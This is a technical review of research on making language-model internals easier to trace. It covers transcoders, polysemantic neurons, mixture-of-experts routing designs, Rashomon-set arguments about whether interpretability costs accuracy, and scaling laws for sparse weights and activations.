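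The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also reproduced the layer's output with about a quarter of the autoencoder's error. This is surprising because the autoencoder receives the output it has to rebuild, while the transcoder has to predict it from the layer's input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can rebuild the output well from convenient directions that the layer doesn't use. A transcoder is more constrained because it must also match the layer's response to each input. The transcoder still did better with K set to 4 or 16 and with two other versions of TopK.

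The transcoder's features were poor copies of the neurons. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the average for incoming weights was only 0.564. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a transcoder feature in an ordinary model as a match for a neuron only if the similarity was above 0.7 for both sets of weights. The average match here would fail that test, even though this layer suits a transcoder unusually well.

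### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test how polysemantic neurons can arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. The dense layer reproduced the outputs fairly well, with a relative squared error of 0.078. They then recorded which dense neurons were active when each sparse neuron was active, and which sparse neurons were active when each dense neuron was active.

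About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity that went with a typical sparse neuron, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. These figures are consistent, since if each of the 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron is used by 160 sparse neurons on average. The four strongest influences on one dense neuron were sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each of which makes a different kind of word more likely next. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons.

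The mixing was also visible in the weights. The researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons behind each dense neuron, giving more influence to those that contributed more. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons.

This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts, and the features came from a model of real text rather than being invented by a researcher. But the dense layer was trained only to copy a sparse one, and an ordinary language model has no sparse layer to copy. The experiment therefore shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that they arise this way in ordinary training.

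## Layers divided into many small experts, 2023 to 2026

Unlike TopK, routing makes a layer's activations sparse without computing every neuron's weighted sum. It divides the layer's neurons into blocks, called experts, and a small extra calculation, the router, selects a few experts for each token before any of their neurons run. Companies adopted the design to build larger models for the same compute, and some researchers hoped that small experts would also be easier to interpret. Tracing a decision through such a layer requires explaining both what the selected experts computed and why the router selected them.

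### Sending each input down a tree

In *Fast Feedforward Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023) used a binary tree as the router, so the route is a decision path. Each branching node is a single neuron whose activation, between 0 and 1, gives the share that goes to the right-hand branch. Each path ends in a leaf, which is a small feedforward layer.

During training, every leaf runs and the output is a weighted mixture of all of them. Suppose a tree has two levels of branching, the first node gives 0.9 to the right, and the next node on that side gives 0.8 to the right. The rightmost leaf has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the leaf beside it has 0.18, and the two leaves on the left share the remaining 0.1. After training, each node rounds these values to 0 or 1, so only the rightmost leaf runs.

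Rounding discards 28% of the mixture in this example, so the nodes' choices need to move closer to all-or-nothing during training. Where this didn't happen by itself, Belcak and Wattenhofer added a penalty on the entropy of each node's choice. A 50-to-50 choice has an entropy of 0.69, and a 98-to-2 choice has an entropy of 0.10. Rounding made little difference below about 0.10.

They tried the layers in a small transformer that classified photographs into ten classes:

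| Neurons in each leaf | Branchings on the path | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer of 128 neurons | 0 | 84.7% |
| 32 | 2 | 83.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 82.8% |
| 1 | 7 | 79.8% |

In the last row, only eight neurons run for each input, seven to choose the route and one to produce the output. Single-layer networks lost more accuracy when their leaves were small. On pictures of clothes, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 86.1% with eight neurons per leaf and to 77.7% with one. Belcak and Wattenhofer attribute this to dividing the inputs too finely. With 128 leaves and 256 examples per training step, each leaf is trained on an average of two examples per step.

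They suggested interpretability as one use for the tree but didn't test it. The arithmetic of a route is easy to follow, since each branching compares one weighted sum with a threshold. But each sum covers all the inputs, such as the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit, so someone can follow seven branchings and still not know what any of them tested. A decision tree that tests one input at each branching doesn't have this problem.

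Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale*, used such trees in language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity rose from 15.83 with ordinary layers to 16.61 with four levels of branching and 17.57 with six. The six-level trees were 11% worse than ordinary layers on this text and 16% worse on Wikipedia text, though Sedghi and colleagues describe the differences as typically within 10%.

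These layers are harder to trace than the original design because they contain many trees side by side. A tree with four levels of branching has 31 nodes, so a layer of 8,000 nodes would have about 260 trees, and every token takes a path through each. Tokens also took the leftmost path through a tree more than half the time, so knowing that a token took it reveals little about the token. This happened because the activation function made training favour left branches. Applying the function after adding up the nodes' outputs balanced the trees but made performance slightly worse. Sedghi and colleagues didn't test whether people could read the paths.

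### A mixture of experts as one wide layer

Most language models with experts use a simpler router, which gives every expert a score and keeps the highest. If $z^{(j)}$ holds the activations of expert $j$ and $W_2^{(j)}$ its outgoing weights, the layer computes

$$y=\sum_j \omega_j\,W_2^{(j)}z^{(j)},\qquad \omega=\text{softmax}(\text{TopK}(W_g x))$$

The router's weights are $W_g$, and $\omega_j$ is zero for every expert the router doesn't select. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that the experts together are the same as one wide feedforward layer. That layer's outgoing matrix is the experts' outgoing matrices placed side by side, and its activations are the experts' activations, each multiplied by its expert's $\omega_j$ and stacked into one long list.

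Take four experts with two neurons each and router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the router keeps two experts, the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose that their activations are (3, 0) and (1, 2). The layer then gives the same output as an ordinary layer of eight neurons with these activations:

$$(2.19,\ 0,\ 0.27,\ 0.54,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The second neuron's output is zero because of its own weights, while the last four are zero because the router skipped them, and they might have been strongly active if they had run. A trace that covers only neurons does not show this difference. The router's scores are weighted sums of the layer's input, so a researcher can calculate how much each channel of the residual stream contributed to the gap between the second expert's score of 1 and the third's score of 0. The calculation helps only if the channels mean something.

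### Choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

Yang and colleagues wanted wide, sparse layers because of an experiment with chess. They trained small language models on written records of games, in which each board position gives a known list of concepts, such as which piece is on which square. For each concept, they found the neuron that detected it best and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences that it detects. They call the average of these scores coverage. Making the feedforward layers four times as wide raised coverage to 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder on the narrower model. Sparser activations usually helped, though the sparsest models were not always the best. They also tried an L1 penalty, but it did little to reduce the number of active neurons and was hard to tune.

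MoE-X makes two changes to an ordinary expert layer. It uses ReLU instead of GeLU inside the experts, which reduced the average number of non-zero activations from about 4,091 to 166. The first figure overstates the difference, because GeLU turns most negative sums into small numbers instead of zeros. MoE-X also replaces the router with one that selects the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

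Counting the active neurons directly would require running every expert. The router instead treats an expert's incoming weights as random draws from normal distributions, and uses their averages and spreads to estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neurons' weighted sums for the current token. For an expert with $D$ neurons,

$$\text{expected number of active neurons} = D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

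where $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ is the probability that a normally distributed sum is positive. With 2,048 neurons, a $\mu/\sigma$ of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a value of −2 predicts about 47, so the router prefers the second expert. The estimates closely followed the real counts, with a correlation stronger than 0.95. This router has no weights of its own, so its choice always has a stated reason. But the reason concerns how many neurons would be active and says nothing about the token's content.

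The table compares models with equal numbers of active parameters on chess. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons can be combined to recover the whole board.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, with GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary experts with the new router | not given | 0.404 | 0.740 |
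| Ordinary experts with ReLU | not given | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts account for nearly all of the gain in coverage. ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction, and the new router adds about 0.01 to each measure.

On ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 22.83 for a dense model and 18.36 for a model with ordinary experts. The dense model was at a disadvantage because it used 124 million parameters per token, while the expert models used 180 million. Adding a sparse autoencoder to the dense model worsened its perplexity to 31.60. Automated descriptions of MoE-X's neurons predicted their activity about as well as descriptions of the autoencoder's features did, and a larger MoE-X did better. MoE-X also avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

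Monet, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), has far more experts, 262,144 in each layer. Each expert combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. Park and colleagues show examples of experts with a clear subject, such as one for chemical compounds. The better of their two versions averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks with 1.4 billion parameters and 51.1% with 4.1 billion, compared with 48.4% and 52.0% for dense models of similar size. In Yang and colleagues' chess test, however, both versions had lower coverage than the dense model, at 0.312 and 0.283. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because experts that share halves can't be selected independently. Sharing halves also makes the router's decisions harder to trace, since a high score for one half raises the scores of all 512 experts that contain it.

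### Are ordinary experts already readable?

Most large language models now use experts, so it matters whether ordinary routing alone makes neurons easier to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on 12 existing models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, types of code and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier that could use only $k$ neurons from one expert or one dense layer. The classifier needs only one neuron if that neuron tracks the concept closely, and many if the concept is spread across them.

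With $k=1$, the best experts often came close to a perfect F1 score, while dense models did much worse. The gap narrowed as $k$ increased. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored below Qwen3, which runs about 6%.

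The comparison favours experts in several ways. An expert's classifier receives only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so they are already partly sorted. This filtering can also unbalance the examples. If nine in ten of an expert's tokens contained the concept, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced examples. Herbst and colleagues also report the best expert for each concept. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts has 1,024 candidates, while a dense model with 16 layers has 16. The results show that expert models contain some very selective neurons, but not how selective a typical neuron is.

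Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts. They found the passages where an expert added most to the residual stream, had a language model summarise the expert's role, and had another model use the summary to recognise new passages. Most summaries had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. They concluded from such cases that experts specialise in narrow tasks more than in broad subjects.

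To check the summaries, they wrote sentences in which a given expert should make a particular word more likely. For most of these sentences, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the word. This test is weak because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so nearly any selected expert that favours the word will pass. The router consistently selected the expert for its own sentences, but left it out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. A random choice would leave it out 87.5% of the time, so the useful evidence is the contrast between the two sets of sentences. These tests show which tokens reach an expert, but not how the router recognises them.

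### Giving every expert its own place to write

Experts with clear roles can still produce unclear outputs, because ordinary experts all add to the same channels of the residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave each expert a separate channel to write to. Their model has 19 layers, each with 768 experts, one per channel, and the router selects 38 experts per token. Each expert reads all the channels, has eight hidden neurons, and writes one number to its channel.

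To score a channel, a language model described it from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then rated how well the description fitted 20 others. Some descriptions are vague enough to fit almost anything, so Mankash and colleagues also rated each channel's passages against another channel's description:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{own rating} - \text{borrowed rating}}{1 - \text{borrowed rating}}$$

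| Model | Loss | Own rating | Borrowed rating | Specificity | Specificity of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary experts | 2.220 | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| One channel per expert | 2.417 | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The correction matters because ordinary experts have the highest uncorrected rating but the lowest specificity. In the first two models, the channels are no more readable than random directions, as expected if nothing distinguishes them from other directions. The new design's channels are more readable than the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, which scored 0.489, but that difference could be due to chance.

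The readable model did slightly better than the dense one for about the same compute, but its perplexity was about 22% higher than that of ordinary experts. The ordinary experts used 3.3% more compute and a third more parameters, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The low specificity of ordinary experts is consistent with the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who examined the neurons inside experts rather than the channels they write to.

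Mankash and colleagues used the channels to trace why the model completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees", to which it gives a probability of 71.5%. At the last token, 38 channels were active in each of 19 layers, 722 in total. From these they picked a chain of four channels, which they had already labelled "numeric literals" (layer 3), "measurement numbers" (layer 7), "quantity and measurement" (layer 8) and "measurements and distances" (layer 13). Setting any of the first three to zero weakened the next channel in the chain more than zeroing at least 95% of the alternatives in the same layer did. Zeroing the fourth had the same kind of effect on the score for "degrees".

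Setting all four to zero lowered that score by 1.79, but the probability fell only to 67.0%. If no other score had changed, the probability would have fallen to about 30%, so the scores of other words must have dropped by nearly as much. The chain therefore explains little about why the model ranked "degrees" above other words. Adding the values of seven channels from this prompt, multiplied by 1.5, to "A rectangle has four" still changed the model's top answer from "sides" to "degrees", while none of 500 comparable random sets did.

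The trace starts from the active channels and doesn't explain why the router selected those 38 experts in each layer. An experiment on artificial data suggests that the selection can be informative. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, and the router's selection gave about 3.0 nats of information about the cause, out of a possible 3.5 if all causes were equally common. The result was about the same for ordinary experts, so giving experts separate channels made their outputs clearer but didn't make the routing more informative.

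### Experts with one linear neuron each

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron and removed its nonlinear function. For a layer input $z$, the output is

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i\;w_i^{\text{out}}\left(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot z\right)$$

Here $w_i^{\text{in}}$ and $w_i^{\text{out}}$ are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and $g_i$ is its gate weight, the router's score for it. The router selects eight neurons, and the full layer adds up 16 such groups, each with its own neurons.

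The router avoids scoring every neuron separately by computing two short lists of scores and giving each neuron the sum of one score from each list. Two lists of 100 scores cover 10,000 neurons. The paper's rule for model sizes gives a model with 4 billion parameters 14 layers of 160,000 neurons each, with only 128 neurons per layer active for any token.

Once the gate weights are fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear, meaning that each input simply has a constant multiplier. Suppose that the router has selected two neurons:

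| Neuron | Incoming weights | Gate weight | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | $6(z_1+z_2)$ |
| B | 1, −1 | 2 | 1 | $2(z_1-z_2)$ |

The output is $8z_1+4z_2$. For the input (1, 2) it is 16, and each input contributes exactly 8. With ReLU, neuron B's sum of −1 would become zero and the output would be 18. Similarly, if the whole transformer's gate weights, attention weights and normalisation divisors are all fixed at their values for one prompt, the final scores are a linear function of the input. RelP makes a similar simplification in Llama, but it also has to freeze part of each neuron's activation function, whereas the neurons here have no activation function.

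The layer is still nonlinear overall, because changing the input changes the gate weights and can change which neurons the router selects. A researcher can partly trace the router, because each gate weight is a weighted sum of the layer's input and can be split exactly among the input channels. While the selection stays the same, the layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums, as a bilinear layer does. Explaining why a neuron was among the top eight is harder, because that also depends on the scores of thousands of other neurons.

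### Equal compute, but a small study of readability

Schug compared the layer with two kinds of dense layer, with ordinary experts, and with PEER, an earlier design whose experts are single neurons. For each of four compute budgets, Schug trained models of several sizes, with up to 4 billion parameters, and compared the best result for each type of layer. The new layer matched or improved on the others' perplexity across the budgets. These budgets are small, and an Nvidia H100 running at peak speed would get through the largest, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, in under two hours. Models trained with the same number of operations can also take different amounts of time to train on current chips.

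Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made the models worse. At 1.2 billion parameters, it raised perplexity from 18.19 to 21.09 with ReLU, 20.84 with GeLU and 20.64 with Swish. Replacing the router with PEER's raised perplexity only to 18.30. Schug concludes that selecting the neurons supplies all the nonlinearity the layer needs. Leaving out the nonlinear function makes the layer easier to analyse and also improves its predictions, which is an unusual combination.

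The evidence on readability comes from a much smaller model, with four layers, trained on simple children's stories. Schug used the gate weights at each token to identify the neurons in use, then searched for other tokens with similar weights. In the third layer, the closest matches for "dog" included "cat", "bunny" and "mouse", and those for "Max" were mostly other names. The closest matches for "wore" had less similar weights and no obvious connection with the word. The router uses similar sets of neurons for some related words, though many of these matches may reflect only the word itself.

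Schug also tested whether the selection affects which facts the model retrieves. The stories often pair a noun with an adjective, as in "The turtle was slow". While the model processed one noun, Schug replaced its gate weights with those from a prompt about another noun and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. This moderately shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective. Replacing the weights at the noun had a stronger effect than replacing them at the word before the prediction, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it processes the noun.

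None of these experiments traces a complete decision or describes what an individual neuron does. The neurons have dense weights, so each takes input from all 256 channels of the residual stream. Neurons that share one of the router's short-list scores tend to be active together. Yang and colleagues blamed this kind of dependence for the weak results of Monet and PEER on chess. Schug did not run that test or repeat the readability study on the larger models.

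### Keeping a record of the router's reasons

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, made the router's choice itself the thing to trace. They gave the routers a separate list of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. Each layer adds an update to this list, and each router combines it with the usual input to score the experts. Because the list is a running sum, its effect on any choice between two experts splits exactly into one part per earlier layer:

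$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot s=\sum_{\ell}\,(w_a-w_b)\cdot\Delta s_\ell$$

Here $s$ is the list, $\Delta s_\ell$ is the update from layer $\ell$, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the router's weights on the list for experts $a$ and $b$. Suppose the list has two numbers, $w_a-w_b$ is (1, −1), and three layers have added (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The list is then (3, 2), and expert $a$'s score is 1 higher than expert $b$'s. The first layer contributed 2 to this difference, the second −1 and the third 0.

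Javat and Kazakov tested this in two families of models with about 1.4 billion parameters and 16 selectable experts per layer. The method added less than 1% to the compute and changed perplexity by +0.19% in one family and −0.06% in the other. Removing the list's contribution changed which two experts the router selected in 87.6% of decisions in the first family and 69.9% in the second. More than 90% of the list's influence, measured in absolute value, came from updates before the most recent one, so tracing only the previous layer would miss most of it.

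The record is exact, but Javat and Kazakov say it isn't a complete causal explanation of routing. The routers' scores also depend on the residual stream, and the record omits that part. The record shows which layers favoured one expert over another, but each update comes from the model's general computation, so explaining why a layer made that update requires tracing the layer itself.

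## Whether easier tracing has to cost accuracy

Most methods so far have made networks less accurate, or avoided this only by using wider layers or more compute, but a few have made them more accurate. One general argument implies that making a network more readable must reduce its accuracy, and another implies that it often needn't. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and language models meet the first argument's conditions better than the second's.

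### What a constraint takes away

A constraint on training shrinks the set of networks that training can choose from. If $A$ is the full set and $B$ is the part that satisfies the constraint, then

$$\min_{f\in B}\text{loss}(f)\ \ge\ \min_{f\in A}\text{loss}(f)$$

A constraint narrows the set of networks that training can choose from, so the best constrained network cannot fit the training data better than the best unconstrained one. But in practice training rarely finds the best network with or without a constraint, and adding one can improve accuracy on new data by preventing the network from memorising errors in the training data. For example, regional tree regularisation improved accuracy on a small data set with some wrong labels.

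Superposition gives a more specific reason to expect a cost. Suppose that 5,000 features matter for predicting text, and that a layer has 100 neurons, each either on or off. If every neuron stands for one feature, the layer can represent 100 features and loses the other 4,900. Alternatively, each feature could have its own random group of five neurons and count as present when all five are on. There are 75,287,520 possible groups, which is plenty, but the groups overlap and can cause false alarms. If two features with no neurons in common are present, ten neurons are on, and these contain 252 groups of five. The expected number of absent features that appear to be present is

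$$5{,}000\times\frac{252}{75{,}287{,}520}\approx 0.017$$

or about one false alarm in 60 such inputs. With five features present and 25 neurons on, there would be about 3.5 false alarms per input, so the scheme works only if few features are present at once.

Each neuron in this scheme belongs to about 250 groups, so someone who sees that it is on learns very little. A layer with one neuron per feature would need 5,000 neurons, 50 times as many. Making a layer readable can therefore make it less accurate, if it drops features, or larger, if it gains neurons. Jermyn and colleagues' toy layers are consistent with this, since the readable ones had a lower loss than ordinary ones once there were more neurons than features.

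The example assumes that networks store features in overlapping groups. Even if they do, some tracing is possible without any constraint, as Arora and colleagues showed with small circuits of ordinary neurons.

### Many models that fit equally well

The argument that easier tracing need not reduce accuracy starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, but he still believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the effect undermines this belief, because a large collection of good models probably includes some simple ones. Rudin had already argued in 2019 for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

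Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the argument precise. For a class of models $F$ whose best member on the training data is $\hat f$, they define the Rashomon set as

$$\{f\in F:\ \text{loss}(f)\le \text{loss}(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

If the loss is the share of wrong answers and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio, $R$, is the fraction of the class in the set.

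Suppose the simple models are a random sample of $k$ models from the class. The chance that none of them is in the Rashomon set is at most $(1-R)^k$. If $R$ is 1%, this bound falls below 1% once $k$ reaches 459. The full theorem also allows for an unlucky sample of training data, and for a class of 100,000 models it requires 526 simple ones. If $R$ is only 0.1%, it requires 5,156.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones. Their more realistic argument assumes that similar models have similar losses and that every complex model has a simple one close to it. A large enough region of good complex models must then contain a simple model. Nobody can measure the relevant Rashomon set directly, because it depends on performance on unseen data, but if very different methods reach similar accuracy, that is an indirect sign that the set is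 large.

A good simple model may exist but be hard to find. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off partly because the tree-building program of the time, CART, relied on rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree. Current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Some of the accuracy lost in sparse networks may similarly come from poor training methods, as Gao and colleagues suspected when many of their neurons went dead.

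### Noise in tables and in text

Rashomon sets are often large for tables of data about people, such as medical or criminal records. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to randomness in the outcomes. If a fraction $\rho$ of yes/no labels is flipped at random, a model with a true error rate of $e$ has a measured error rate of

$$e' = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e$$

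If a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simple one in 8%, flipping a fifth of the labels changes these rates to 23% and 24.8%, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the complex model's measured error rate also grows, from about 0.7 points to 1.3. The noise therefore makes a clear difference between the models hard to distinguish from chance.

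Noise also makes complex models do worse on new data than on their training data, so a careful analyst switches to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues found in 19 data sets that good models make up a larger share of simpler classes. When they added noise to four data sets, the standard check on held-out data favoured shallower decision trees.

When Rudin predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler model also let power engineers spot problems in the data, and fixing these improved accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that most real tabular datasets seem to have a large Rashomon effect, but that it is easy to construct cases with a tiny Rashomon set.

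There are good reasons to doubt that this evidence carries over to language. Rudin says that vision and language problems have little noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and that extremely complex networks dominate both fields. Predicting the next word doesn't fit this description well, because most sentences can continue in several ways. But language models learn from far more data. With a billion cases instead of 1,000, the standard error in the example above would be about 0.001 points, and the complex model's advantage would be obvious despite the noise.

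The meaning of "simple" also differs. Rudin means models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, whereas even a very sparse language model has around a million non-zero weights. A weaker version of the argument may still hold, that equally accurate networks of the same size can differ in how readable they are. Jermyn and colleagues found such differences in their toy models, but no theorem guarantees that a readable network exists among equally good large language models.

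### How much a zero weight costs

Engineers have studied sparsity at larger scales because skipping zeros can save memory and computation. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 image models with up to 87.5% of their weights at zero. They fitted this formula for the loss:

$$L=\left(a_S(1-S)^{b_S}+c_S\right)N^{-b_N}+\left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D}+c$$

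Here $S$ is the share of weights at zero, $N$ the number of non-zero weights and $D$ the amount of training data. The other symbols are fitted constants. Sparsity changes only the factor in front of $N^{-b_N}$, so its effect is equivalent to changing the model's size. For a language model with 10 million non-zero weights, the results work out as follows:

| Weights at zero | Total weights, including zeros | Dense model with the same loss |
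|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 million | 15.9 million |
| 75% | 40 million | 21.6 million |
| 87.5% | 80 million | 26.3 million |

Every sparse model in the table does better than a dense model with 10 million weights and worse than a dense model of its own total size. Whether sparsity lowers accuracy therefore depends on whether the researcher holds fixed the number of nonzero weights or the total number of weights, as Gao and colleagues also found. The benefit of adding more zeros shrinks quickly. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results when only one weight in 64 was left, probably because of imperfect training. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep one weight in 1,000, which is far outside the range of this formula.

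The comparison also depends on whether the hardware can skip weights that are zero. Suppose a sparse and a dense language model have the same number of non-zero weights and the same training compute. If the hardware skips every zero, a model with half its weights at zero performs better once training lasts a little under three times the most efficient length for a dense model. If the hardware skips none, training has to last about 70 times that most efficient length.

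In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found a simpler rule for models that start dense and lose weights during training. The final loss of such a model depends on its average number of weights over training. For example, a model might keep 100 million weights for the first quarter of training, shrink steadily to 20 million over the next half, and stay there. Its average is 25 + 30 + 5 = 60 million, so its loss should match that of a dense model with 60 million weights trained on the same text, although it ends with a third as many. The rule held for models with 20 to 80% of their weights at zero.

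Both groups measured how well the models predicted but did not test whether anyone could trace a decision through them. Judging by Sheng and Fu's results with similarly sparse models, these models may not be sparse enough to trace.

### Sparse activations in models built for speed

Many recent language models use gated layers with a smooth function called SiLU. Unlike functions based on ReLU, SiLU produces no exact zeros that a program could skip. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that an average of 92.7% of feedforward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses squared ReLU.

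A scaling law in *Q-Sparse* (2024) suggests how the cost of sparse activations changes with size. For a model with $N$ parameters and a share $S$ of activations at zero,

$$L=E+\frac{B+C\,e^{\beta/(1-S)}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

When the fraction $S$ of activations at zero is fixed, the extra loss due to sparsity shrinks as the model grows. But this extra loss rises steeply at extreme sparsity, because the exponent $\beta/(1-S)$ is $2\beta$ with half the activations at zero, $10\beta$ with 90% and $100\beta$ with 99%.

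Google's Spark Transformer, which You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, describe, is a version of the language model Gemma-2 with sparse feedforward layers and sparse attention. Each feedforward layer uses 1,024 of its 2,304 input channels to score the neurons, and the rest only to compute the values of the neurons it selects. Sorting the scores would be slow, so the layer estimates a cut-off from their mean and standard deviation:

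$$\text{cut-off}=\text{mean}+1.41\times\text{standard deviation}$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 8% exceed the cut-off. The layer subtracts the cut-off from those scores and sets the others to zero. An L1 penalty produces the same operation in the simplest case. The design matters for accuracy, because applying TopK to the ordinary Gemma-2 layer at the same sparsity raised the training loss considerably more than this layer did.

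*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes gated models trained from scratch with ReLU and a mild L1 penalty. In December 2026, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues showed in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating* how to make an already trained model sparse. They replace SiLU with a function that matches it for positive inputs and is zero for negative ones, then continue training with an L1 penalty. The penalty's strength rises by 3% at each step if too few activations are zero and falls by about 3% if too many are. The researcher can therefore choose the sparsity in advance, which is normally the advantage of a hard constraint.

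The table gives the results for the largest model in each of these works:

| Source | Parameters | Active neurons | Compared with a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | 2 billion | 8% | Nearly equal on standard benchmarks |
| *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | 2 billion | 24 per layer on average | 48.8% against 49.1% on seven tasks |
| Lomeli and colleagues | 5.8 billion | 11% | Loss 0.54% higher |

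The drop in performance is small but not always negligible. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, Lomeli et al.'s method raised the loss from 2.145 to 2.160, which increased perplexity by 1.5%. Average accuracy on 12 tasks fell by 0.4 points in one of their own models and by 1.6 points in Qwen3-1.7B, an existing model. In a mixture-of-experts model, making the activations inside the experts similarly sparse raised the loss by about 4%. Models also perform worse when too few neurons are active. You et al. saw worse results in short training runs with 3% active, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* began to lose accuracy below 0.5%, or about 28 neurons per layer.

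All three works tested speed and accuracy, but not whether the neurons were easier to understand. Schug tested both, but studied readability only in a very small model. Sparsity that reduces accuracy almost not at all can still leave far too many active neurons to trace. With 8% of its neurons active, the Spark Transformer uses about 1,106 per layer for every token, or nearly 29,000 across its 26 layers. Each of these neurons has dense weights and may have several meanings.

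The average number of active neurons also understates how hard some tokens are to trace. In the models trained with an L1 penalty, the highest number of neurons activated by any token in a layer was often more than ten times the average. Fragments of web links and words such as "couldn" activated the fewest neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. The tokens that carry the most information about a passage therefore tend to have the most neurons to trace.
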